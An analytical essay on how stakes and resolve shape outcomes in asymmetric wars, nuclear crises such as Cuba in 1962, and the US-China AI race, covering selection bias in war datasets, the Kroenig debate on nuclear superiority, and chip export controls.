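Great powers also choose their aims, and a state that cares little about a dispute may choose to pressure its opponent because it isn't willing to make the effort that conquest would take. Its low stake would then explain both the aim and the failure. The difference between 75 and 20 per cent is good evidence that strong states struggle when they need an opponent to give in. It is weaker evidence that their opponents cared more than they did, because Sullivan measured aims and not either side's stake.

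### The disputes that never became wars

Like Briffa's sample, these studies leave out disputes that end before a war or intervention begins. A weak state that cares little about a strong state's demand will usually have given in by then.

Suppose strong states make demands on 100 weaker ones, and the weaker state cares more about the issue in only 30 disputes. If 27 of those 30 weaker states fight, but only 7 of the other 70 do, the weaker side cares more in 27 of the 34 wars, or 79 per cent. A historian who studied only the wars would conclude that weak states usually care more, although they did so in fewer than a third of the disputes.

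Selection could also produce the link Mack saw between weakness and high stakes. Suppose fighting would do 20 units of damage to a weak state. If the state has one chance in four of winning, fighting is worthwhile only if the stake is above 80 units. If it has one chance in ten, the stake must be above 200. Among states that choose to fight, the weakest will therefore tend to have the most at stake, even if weak states in general care no more than others. Mack's rule would then fit a list of wars but fail to predict how a weak state would respond to a new demand.

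Lists of asymmetric wars leave out cases where the weaker side decides not to fight a war it could not win, as Czechoslovakia did in 1968. Mack discusses that invasion as an unequal conflict, but Arreguín-Toft's appendix omits it while including Hungary in 1956. Few people died in Czechoslovakia compared with his threshold of 1,000 battle deaths a year, so the invasion is not counted as a victory for the strong.

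The strong side also chooses which wars to fight. It can count an opponent's soldiers, and will avoid a war if the opposing army looks too large. The wars it loses will tend to be those in which it misjudged something it could not count, such as the opponent's determination. This might be why Sullivan found no clear effect of relative capabilities. Even if strength had a large influence on who won, the effect would show up mainly in which disputes led to an intervention.

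Lists of wars exaggerate how often the weaker side cares more, and because of selection they may also understate how much caring more helps it. If almost every weak side that fights is very determined, their determination will vary little, and a comparison of wars will find that it explains little about who wins. A study of professional basketball players would understate how much height helps for the same reason.

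### Is resolve the cause?

The evidence is strongest for one half of Mack's claim, that great powers often lose because they are unwilling to continue. France and the United States both withdrew with most of their means unused and were still able to send another army. An outsider could have seen their unwillingness during the wars from the number of troops sent, the requests refused and the state of public opinion. The explanation therefore does not have to treat defeat as proof that the great power lacked resolve.

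The other half, that weak states fight harder because they are weak and have everything to lose, has much less support. North Vietnam's survival did not require it to conquer the South, and a resistance may owe its strength to nationalism, anger or confidence, which can make a side as determined as a high stake would. Arreguín-Toft uses "interest" and "resolve" interchangeably because he thinks they always move together, but Mueller's account of Vietnam suggests that they don't.

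Mack doubted that anyone could test his theory statistically, because he thought "interest" was too vague to measure and there were too few wars of this kind to compare. He considered following one or a few wars over time, but thought such work had produced only modest results so far. Such a study could at least test whether estimates of each side's stake, made in the first year, predicted which side would give up. To deal with selection bias, it would also have to include disputes that the weaker side settled without fighting.

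Determination alone is not enough for the weaker side to win. The Murids fought for almost thirty years and lost because Russia kept fighting until it had cleared the forests. Cuban rebels fought Spain for ten years from 1868 and were also beaten. Determination let both movements prolong their wars, and that would have won them the war against an enemy that was ready to leave.

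## Stakes and nuclear superiority in crises

France could leave Algeria without fearing for Paris, but in a crisis between two nuclear powers, either side may suffer terrible damage within hours, even the one with more weapons. Neither would sensibly choose a nuclear war over a disputed city or island, and each knows this about the other, so a plain threat to start one is hard to believe.

Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) how such states can still put pressure on each other. A state can make war a little more likely, for example by putting bombers on alert or stopping ships at sea, and leave its opponent to end the danger by backing down. He compared this to two climbers roped together near a cliff. One can frighten the other by moving towards the edge, where the ground is loose, because both may fall even though neither would jump.

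Schelling called a nuclear crisis a competition in risk-taking. The danger comes from things that leaders cannot fully control, such as a radar fault or a submarine captain out of contact with his headquarters. The two sides take turns raising the risk until one decides the prize is no longer worth it or a disaster happens.

### The highest risk worth running

Suppose that a side gets W if it prevails and C if it concedes, and loses D in a nuclear war. If it stands firm, there is a probability p of disaster, and otherwise its opponent backs down. Standing firm is then worth (1 − p)W − pD on average, while conceding is worth C. The side should stand firm as long as

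p < (W − C) / (W + D)

The top of the fraction is the side's stake, and political scientists call the whole fraction its critical risk.

| Value of prevailing | Value of conceding | Loss in a nuclear war | Highest risk worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 990 | 1% |
| 10 | −50 | 990 | 6% |
| 10 | 0 | 490 | 2% |
| 10 | 0 | 157 | 6% |

The first row might describe a state that would like to gain a piece of territory, and the second a state that would be humiliated by giving it up. The state in the third row has the same modest ambition as the first, but enough nuclear superiority to halve the damage it would suffer.

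Because the loss in a nuclear war is so much larger than the prize, the highest risk of war a side will accept is roughly its stake divided by that loss. Doubling the stake raises this limit about as much as halving the damage. If both sides have only 10 to gain, superiority decides the crisis, since the superior side will run a 2 per cent risk and the other 1 per cent. Superiority isn't enough against an opponent that would lose 50 by conceding. To match that opponent, the superior side would have to cut its own loss to about 157, which means preventing 84 per cent of the damage. Extra warheads could do this only by destroying most of the enemy's weapons before they were launched.

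The formula assumes that the opponent is sure to back down if no disaster happens. If there is only an even chance of that, and the first state would otherwise concede, its limit falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

A series of small risks can also add up to more than anyone would have accepted at the start. A state that survives a 1 per cent risk but whose opponent has not backed down faces the same choice as before, much like a state that has already fought five months of a war of attrition. Ten such steps carry a total risk of nearly 10 per cent.

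### The case for stakes

Several political scientists concluded that stakes matter more than arsenals in nuclear crises. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing argued in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977) that the outcome of a crisis depends largely on which side has more resolve, and that resolve depends mainly on the interests each side has at stake. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), Robert Jervis added that once each side can retaliate after absorbing an attack, neither can protect itself by having more weapons. He thought this favours the state defending the status quo, which usually cares more about keeping what it has than its rival does about taking it.

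Richard Betts's *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) compares explanations based on the balance of interests with those based on the balance of power, and finds neither satisfactory. In his view, American presidents who made nuclear threats were not consciously bluffing, but were also unprepared for the consequences if the threats failed. If he is right, they had never decided how much risk they would accept.

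### Does a larger arsenal help?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, accepts that crises are competitions in risk-taking but argues that arsenals affect them. A state with more weapons than its opponent expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk of one. This raises its resolve without changing its stake, as in the third row of the table.

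In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, the nuclear strategy specialist Charles Glaser wrote that the argument does not answer the established case that superiority means little when each side can destroy the other. Kroenig measures damage partly by the number of cities and people lost, and believes a superior state can warn its enemy that the enemy would lose more people. But the formula does not include that comparison. A leader who expects to lose fifty cities has the same limit whether the enemy would lose fifty or two hundred. The superior state's advantage has to come from losing fewer of its own cities, or from the enemy losing more than it otherwise would.

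Kroenig tested his theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the attack on the Indian parliament in 2001. He split each crisis into pairs of opposing states, which gave him 26 pairs, and counted each pair twice, once from each side. He took the outcomes mainly from the International Crisis Behavior project's dataset, which records whether each participant achieved its goals. He controlled for conventional strength, the ability to retaliate after a first strike, and what was at stake.

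In nuclear crises, states with the larger arsenal achieved their goals 53 per cent of the time, and states with the smaller one 15 per cent of the time. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his later book, reports that states with the larger arsenal were more than ten times as likely to succeed. The raw percentages differ by a factor of only three and a half, so the larger estimate presumably comes from the statistical model and depends on whether the model correctly adjusts for other differences.

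Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, recalls that he began the research expecting superiority not to matter, and worked out his explanation after seeing the correlation. His initial expectation makes it less likely that he went looking for the result, but he tested the theory on the same crises that suggested it.

### Why nuclear threats often fail

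Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached the opposite conclusion in an article in the same journal issue. They examined more than 200 compellent threats, which are demands that another state change the status quo, backed by a threat of force. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II*, a summary for a blog debate with Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) report that nuclear states succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, compared with more than 30 per cent for other states.

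Their explanation rests partly on stakes. A state that demands something new has been living without it, so it can rarely claim that its survival depends on getting it. Pakistan, for example, wants Kashmir badly but has managed without it for decades. Nuclear weapons are also a poor way to take territory, because they kill the people there and can make the land uninhabitable. A state that used them to win a concession would face sanctions, isolation and perhaps war. The target therefore has good reason to doubt a threat to use them.

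These results do not directly contradict Kroenig's, because he compared nuclear states with each other and counted successful deterrence as a victory. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 to 1996, the United States sent an aircraft carrier while China held military exercises, and China did not attack Taiwan. Kroenig counts this as an American win. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as at most a success for deterrence, which does not show whether superiority helps a state extract concessions.

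Many of the American threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann list, such as those against Panama in 1989 and Serbia in 1999, targeted countries without nuclear weapons. Those disputes carried no shared risk of nuclear war for either side to manipulate, so their outcomes are weak evidence about a competition in risk-taking.

Kroenig (2013) also criticized the threat data themselves, because some of the tests imply that weaker states make more successful threats. He found this so implausible that he thought other researchers should stop using the dataset. A less drastic explanation may be that the data, like lists of wars, leave out weak states that gave in early, so the threats that strong states do make are mostly against unusually determined opponents.

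### Twenty crises are not many

The superior side won more of Kroenig's 20 crises than the inferior side did. Sechser and Fuhrmann count 10 wins for the superior side and say this is no better than a coin toss, which is misleading because neither side won in 8 of the others. The inferior side won 4: the Soviet Union over Suez, the Berlin Wall and Angola, and Israel against the Soviet Union in 1967. Kroenig makes the same comparison, finding that the superior side won 55 per cent of crises and the inferior side 20 per cent. He counts 11 wins for the superior side because he treats the Sino-Soviet border war of 1969 as a Soviet win, while the original dataset has it as a stalemate.

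In two of these crises, both a superior and an inferior side won. Of the 10 crises won by only one kind of side, the superior side won 8. If each outcome were a coin toss, the superior side would win at least 8 of 10 about one time in 18. With Kroenig's verdict on the border war included, the superior side won 9 of 11, and it would win at least that many by chance about one time in 30.

Other reasonable decisions push the result the other way. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, would drop the Congo crisis of 1964, because American involvement was limited to helping a Belgian rescue mission. They would also drop Israel in 1967, because the head of American intelligence told a White House meeting that May that there were no nuclear weapons in the area. And they doubt that either India or Pakistan was clearly superior in 1999 or 2001, since estimates of India's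 arsenal ranged from almost nothing to 90 weapons. With these changes the score is 6 to 2. A fair coin tossed eight times would come up heads at least six times about one time in seven.

Higgins and colleagues also found a more technical problem. Kroenig counted each pair of states twice, and the two records are not independent because one side's victory usually rules out the other's. He tried to allow for this, but an error in his data sorted the 52 records into 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the error raised the probability of seeing so strong a link by chance from 0.003 to 0.039. A further correction for the small sample raised it to 0.072, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. This is still some evidence that superiority helps, but much weaker evidence than Kroenig claimed.

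Higgins and colleagues found a more consistent link between winning and being able to retaliate after a first strike. This fits the formula, because a state that can always hit back keeps its opponent's expected loss high and therefore its opponent's limit low. However, the finding rests on the same few crises, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from them.

More careful statistics can't fully solve these problems, because few crises were between states that differed only in their arsenals, and the other differences might explain who won. Superiority may also be a sign of stakes, since a state with worldwide commitments has more reason to build a large arsenal. The Soviet Union won in Angola in 1975 as the inferior side and in Afghanistan in 1979 as the superior one. The extra warheads probably didn't decide the outcome in Afghanistan, which was on the Soviet border and far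 from anything the United States was then willing to fight for.

### Crises of different kinds

The studies may also disagree because they mix crises that work differently. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) argues that this mixing makes results sensitive to the choice of cases and methods. It classifies crises by whether either side has reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation.

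Schelling's account fits best when neither side has reason to strike first but leaders could lose control of events. When leaders have firm control and no reason to strike first, Bell and Macdonald expect conventional forces to decide the outcome. The nuclear balance matters more when striking first looks attractive.

Brendan Green and Austin Long object that conventional forces can never settle a crisis between nuclear states, because a conventional victory stands only if the loser chooses not to escalate. In *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2019), Bell and Macdonald reply that the objection is true only by definition, since Green and Long assume that the loser always has a political reason to use nuclear weapons.

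*Threading the Needle* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that a state can sometimes coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited conventional success. The state has to win while holding back enough to avoid a nuclear response, so such opportunities should be rare. Nuclear superiority also plays only a limited role in this account.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Within two weeks Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw them in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private one that it would remove its own missiles from Turkey.

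On the superiority account, Khrushchev gave way because he had far more to fear from a war. Green and Long think that an American first strike would probably have destroyed much, and perhaps all, of the Soviet force able to reach the United States. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser who helped sketch such an attack in 1961, later recalled that the Soviet Union had only 6 or 7 operational long-range missiles and a few more at test sites, and that its bombers were on very low alert. American planners expected some Soviet weapons to get through, but under the formula superiority helps as long as it greatly reduces the damage.

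Someone who thinks stakes explain how crises end would point out that Cuba is close to Florida and that Kennedy feared how backing down would affect Berlin, where the Soviet Union was pressing the Western allies to leave. Khrushchev could remove the missiles and be no worse off than he had been that spring.

Someone who did not know how the Cuban missile crisis ended could have made a decent case that the Soviet Union had more at stake. Green and Long quote an official American history that calls the Soviet strategic position in 1962 "little short of desperate". Missiles in Cuba offered a quick remedy and protected an ally that the United States had tried to overthrow. Green and Long call the balance of resolve "basically impossible to code ex ante", meaning before the result is known. This problem equally limits Kroenig's attempt to control for stakes and any attempt to show that stakes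 decide crises.

The participants' statements do not settle whether superiority mattered. Robert McNamara and other members of Kennedy's administration said two decades later that it had not mattered much. Green and Long discount this because these men were by then campaigning on nuclear policy and had spoken more favourably of American superiority during the crisis. They add that two weeks before the crisis began, Kennedy said a confrontation over Berlin might be better then than later, when the military balance would be less favourable.

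Bell and Macdonald give more weight to what Kennedy said during the crisis, when he was more consistently sceptical. The two pairs of scholars also disagree about his remark that in extremis everybody would use nuclear weapons. Green and Long think he went on to imply that a massive first strike would be better than using a few small weapons. Bell and Macdonald quote his next sentence, about the risk of any nuclear use getting out of control, and read it as doubt that Cuba was worth such risks.

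All of this evidence concerns American thinking. Nuclear superiority could have worked by frightening Khrushchev, whatever Kennedy thought of it, and Soviet records would be better evidence of whether it did.

Another, simpler explanation is that the United States had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba and could have invaded it. Stakes, nuclear superiority and conventional strength therefore all predict that the Soviet Union would withdraw its missiles, so the most famous nuclear crisis does little to show which factor mattered most.

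The Berlin Wall is more useful for separating the effect of nuclear superiority from other factors. Kaysen's memorandum on a first strike dates from September 1961, weeks after East Germany began building the wall, so American superiority was not much smaller than it would be over Cuba. The Soviet Union still got its way, and the International Crisis Behavior project records a Soviet victory. Stakes explain this well, since East Germany was losing its population through Berlin, while the wall did not threaten the Western garrisons in the city. But the United States cared most about keeping those garrisons there, and they stayed. A scholar who took that as the American goal could record the crisis as a success for the side with more warheads.

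## Does a state behind in AI have more at stake?

After sixty years, historians still disagree about what the superpowers had at stake in the Cuban missile crisis. The stakes in the AI race between the United States and China are harder to judge, because nobody has won it and the two countries may want different things from it. The United States has the most capable models, so it is the leader and China is the laggard.

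Much of the American debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match or outperform people at most mental work. Some American officials and executives believe that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage its rival could never overcome. If they are right, both countries have an enormous amount at stake, but the one that is behind doesn't necessarily have more.

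### Being behind does not raise a stake by itself

A state's stake is the difference in value to it between winning and losing, so it does not depend on who is ahead today. Suppose that ending up ahead is worth 100 to either state and ending up behind is worth -100. The leader and the laggard then both have 200 at stake. China would have more at stake than the United States only if ending up behind were worse for China, or if ending up ahead were better.

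Mack's explanation of unequal wars does not apply to the AI race either. The Algerians had more at stake than the French because a French army was in Algeria and no Algerian army could reach Paris. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither has troops in the other's country.

The leader might have the higher stake for psychological reasons. People usually weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and the leader has something to lose. If losses count double, the leader's stake in the example is 400 and the laggard's is still 200.

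However, this depends on what each side thinks it already has. Chinese officials also present themselves as defending something. In November 2026, after the United States tightened its limits on AI chip sales, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused it of suppressing China's high-tech industries. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chip*, he promised to safeguard China's legitimate rights and interests. If Chinese leaders regard technological independence as theirs by right, they will see falling further behind as a loss, and loss aversion will raise both sides' stakes.

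### What China fears

Influential Americans have described plans for using a lead in AI that a Chinese official could reasonably find alarming. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts the "entente strategy" that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in a 2024 essay. Under this strategy, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face an army that AI had made superior.

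For the Chinese Communist Party, accepting that offer would mean giving up its monopoly on power. American writers also fear for democracy if China wins, but they are guessing at China's intentions, while Amodei published his own. He was not speaking for the government, though the Biden administration also tried to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips.

China therefore already has experience of depending on a rival for an essential technology. In an article for The Wire China, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke describe a 2024 resolution, drafted by Xi Jinping and other members of the Politburo, that includes plans to overcome China's technological chokepoints. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying it was "very important for China" to stop further export controls.

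This is good evidence that China cares about getting chips, but weaker evidence that it cares about building AGI first. A country that only wanted to automate its factories would also resent losing its supply of chips.

Nuclear weapons limit how bad defeat in the AI race could be. The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against such a power. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off any network. Even a state with a huge economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear rival.

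Fearon's argument implies that both countries have less at stake, though the reduction may not be equal. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more reason to worry that he is wrong. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. If Chinese leaders believed that an American breakthrough could disarm them, they would act as though their stake were very high. Nuclear weapons also don't stop economic pressure, the kind of coercion China faces now.

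### What the United States fears

The leader also has a lot to lose. In Baik's patent example, the established monopolist has the larger stake because a newcomer's success would end its monopoly. The United States is in a similar position, since its firms sell the chips, cloud services and models that much of the world uses.

The American economy also has a lot at stake in AI. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, American economic growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1 per cent without information processing equipment and software. But this stake depends mostly on whether AI is profitable, and only partly on whether the US beats China. If AI turns out to be much less useful than investors expect, American shareholders will lose a lot of money even if every Chinese developer goes bankrupt.

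Some Americans claim that far more than money is at stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance.

Many of these people benefit if the government agrees with them. Transformer reports that Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres. It also reports that a website funded by Andreessen's firm opposed a Californian safety bill on the ground that it would help China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded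 that this was a sales pitch. The fear may still be sincere and correct, but these interests make the claims poor evidence of how much America has at stake.

The government's own behaviour is better evidence. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China its H200, a powerful chip about one generation behind its best. The plan included a 25 per cent fee for the American government, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). A government that thought its survival depended on staying ahead would hardly have let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up, in return for a share of the revenue.

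Trump's advisers had a different idea of what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. On these views, selling chips to China was a way to win. Administrations, and even people within the same administration, therefore disagree about what the United States has at stake.

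### Are they competing for the same prize?

Chinese plans put much less emphasis on AGI. China's State Council said in 2017 that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only this about AGI: China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

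Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued in 2025 that China was not racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. An article in Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which such a project would need. The two accounts are not independent, because the article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

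Official documents are also an unreliable guide to ambition. American companies gain by exaggerating the race, but China may gain by playing it down, because in the lottery contest a high stake helps a laggard less if it alarms the leader. A Chinese government that badly wanted AGI would therefore have good reason to talk about factories and pensions instead. A national project that used a large share of the country's best chips would be harder to hide, so the absence of one is better evidence of China's aims than the wording of its plans.

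Chinese companies talk more openly about AGI, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Some prominent Chinese scientists want it too, but doubt that larger language models will produce it, and think an AI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe five races between the United States and China. The two countries compete to build the best models, to use AI in their armed forces, to spread it through their economies and to supply it to the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both would do better to avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States narrowly leads the race to AGI but is in a far weaker position in the others.

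If they are right, the laggard in one race may be the leader in another. China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. China's larger manufacturing sector surely doesn't explain the whole fivefold difference. The United States is behind in the race to automate factories, so if laggards care more, it should care more than China about that race.

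The two countries would also share some losses. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An accidental war would be terrible for both countries whoever had the better models, so the risk of one adds little to either country's stake in winning the race, though it gives both a reason to be careful.

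### What their spending suggests

In a lottery contest where neither side's budget is capped, spending is proportional to stakes, so we can use the two sides' spending to compare their stakes without relying on their statements.

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in Transformer, says American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres, while Chinese developers focus on efficiency, adoption and physical products. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That is very hard to reconcile with these figures, and his company was selling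 AI services to the Pentagon.

Direct government spending is much smaller. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is less than 1 per cent of even $200 billion. Chinese public spending is harder to add up because about 80 per cent of government support for Chinese industry is local, according to CSIS, and would not appear in the central government's budget.

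Most of the money spent on AI in the United States and China comes from firms, which invest to make a profit and would spend it even if their governments did not care who won. Taken literally, the model would imply that the United States has several times as much at stake as China, but the spending gap is poor evidence of that.

A country's total spending also depends on how many of its firms are competing. Suppose five equally able firms, four American and one Chinese, compete in a lottery contest with r equal to 1 for a market worth 100 to the winner. Each spends 16, so American spending is 64 and Chinese spending is 16, a fourfold gap even though every firm has the same stake and neither government has any. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think something like this is happening, and that American companies are mainly racing each other. China also has many rival developers, so the number of firms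 cannot explain the whole gap.

Government spending on things firms wouldn't do anyway, such as subsidies or computing power the state buys itself, would be a clearer sign of a state's stake. Neither the American nor the Chinese government's direct spending looks like that of a country that believes it will be conquered if it comes second. Indirect costs may be more revealing. For years, the United States refused to sell chips to China and lost the export revenue.

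### Why China might spend less

China may care less about having the best model, which would fit the modest wording of its plans and the lack of a central project. That would not mean that China cares less about AI, or about its rivalry with the United States in general.

Another explanation is that China cannot spend more. If so, its spending sets only a lower limit on how much it has at stake. In the earlier example, the laggard with a budget of 20 spent about as much as the leader, even when it had six times as much at stake.

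If export controls only made chips more expensive, for example by forcing companies to buy from smugglers, the lottery contest predicts that the ratio of Chinese to American spending would stay the same. China would get fewer chips for its money and lose more often. Its relative spending would fall only if the controls stopped it from buying chips at any price it was willing to pay. The model can therefore explain the gap in spending by a shortage of chips, but not by higher prices alone.

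Chinese firms also have less capital. In January 2026, the technology companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about a quarter of Nvidia's value and less than Tesla's. CSIS says that Chinese subsidies make this worse because they encourage so much competition that profits fall, and because investors dislike not knowing how long the support will last. About a third of subsidised industries get support for only one year. But the government could lend to AI developers through state banks or pay for data centres itself, so a shortage of capital is a better explanation for firms holding back than for the state doing so.

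China may also be choosing to spend on applications of AI instead of frontier models. CSIS describes China's strategy as building cheaper models for particular uses, sharing them openly and putting AI into manufacturing and consumer products. The idea is that useful applications will pay off sooner than better frontier models. The strategy has had some success abroad. For example, the American company Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service.

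However, surveys and estimates differ on whether China is ahead in using AI. A July 2024 survey found that 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. A McKinsey survey published in March 2025 found almost equal use in Greater China and North America, at 56 and 57 per cent. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI and 26.3 per cent in the United States, although China still had about 2.6 times as many users because of its larger population.

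China may also have chosen to focus on deployment because it is short of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would not make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, the choice is weak evidence of how much China would spend on AGI if it could get the chips.

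### What happened when the limit loosened

The chip sales that Trump allowed in December 2025 were a chance to tell these explanations apart. If Chinese companies had been short of chips, they should have rushed to buy them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that chip companies asked for permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026.

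This looks like a lot of unmet demand, though applicants who expect to get only part of what they request have a reason to ask for too much. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists several approvals, each for 75,000 chips from one supplier to one customer. The repeated figure suggests that the government set a ceiling.

Some of the buyers also fit the deployment explanation. The ride-hailing company DiDi had approval for nearly 100,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD, more than twice the 43,000 approved for Baidu, which develops large language models. DiDi probably wanted them for things like self-driving cars and had little reason to build a frontier model.

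But hardly any of the chips arrived. Outlook India, citing Reuters, reports that about ten Chinese companies had been cleared to buy the H200 by May 2026 but none had received any. In July, a Commerce Department official said that shipments had begun but were very few.

Companies did not receive chips that already had licences, so something other than a shortage of licences must have held them up. It might have been the strict conditions on the sales, the fee, or pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips. If Beijing was holding up deliveries, China was partly limiting its own computing power, accepting weaker models now to become independent later. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within a few years would be unlikely to make that choice.

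### Where export controls stand

The United States has since tightened its controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one, and those already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

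That limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Only months earlier, the same department had approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba alone. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so it hurts companies training large models much more than it hurts some everyday uses of AI.

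The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter reports the sale. It formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

Congress may go further. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips. The Match Act would restrict the machines that Dutch and Japanese companies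 sell to Chinese chipmakers. None of the bills was law yet, but Nvidia had already stopped selling H200s to China.

These measures followed a scandal over chip smuggling, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had reached China. The American stake in the race can't have changed much between December 2025 and November 2026, but the government went from approving the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to China to restricting China's ability to rent even a thousand. Policy is therefore at best a rough guide to a state's stake, because scandals and elections also affect it.

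### A cap or a spur?

Export controls limit the computing power that China can buy, but they may also push it to make its own chips. Chinese analysts cited in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) think that stricter rules could leave China somewhat short of computing power, and that its customers' demand for cheap AI could speed up the move to domestic chips.

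The best argument against the controls, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, is that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei, its main Chinese rival, gets a protected market in which to grow and improve. Huang makes the same argument. He has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives, and investors seem to see an opportunity in Chinese chips. Moore Threads, which designs processors like Nvidia's, was among the high-profile Shanghai stock listings that CSIS mentions.

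US export controls on chips could also spur China by raising its stake. They show that the United States is willing to use a technological lead against it, which makes China's fear of coercion more reasonable. But a higher stake can't make a side spend more if it is already at its limit, and China can't buy more Blackwell chips however much it wants them. It can put more money and people into making chips, building power stations and training engineers, which would raise the limit later.

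The cap therefore takes effect immediately, years before the spur does. Which matters more depends on how long China needs to produce good chips in large numbers, and on how soon AI becomes decisive, if it ever does. The Match Act is meant to weaken the spur by denying China the tools to make chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the act's supporters think it could make it harder for China to compete with Nvidia in the long term.

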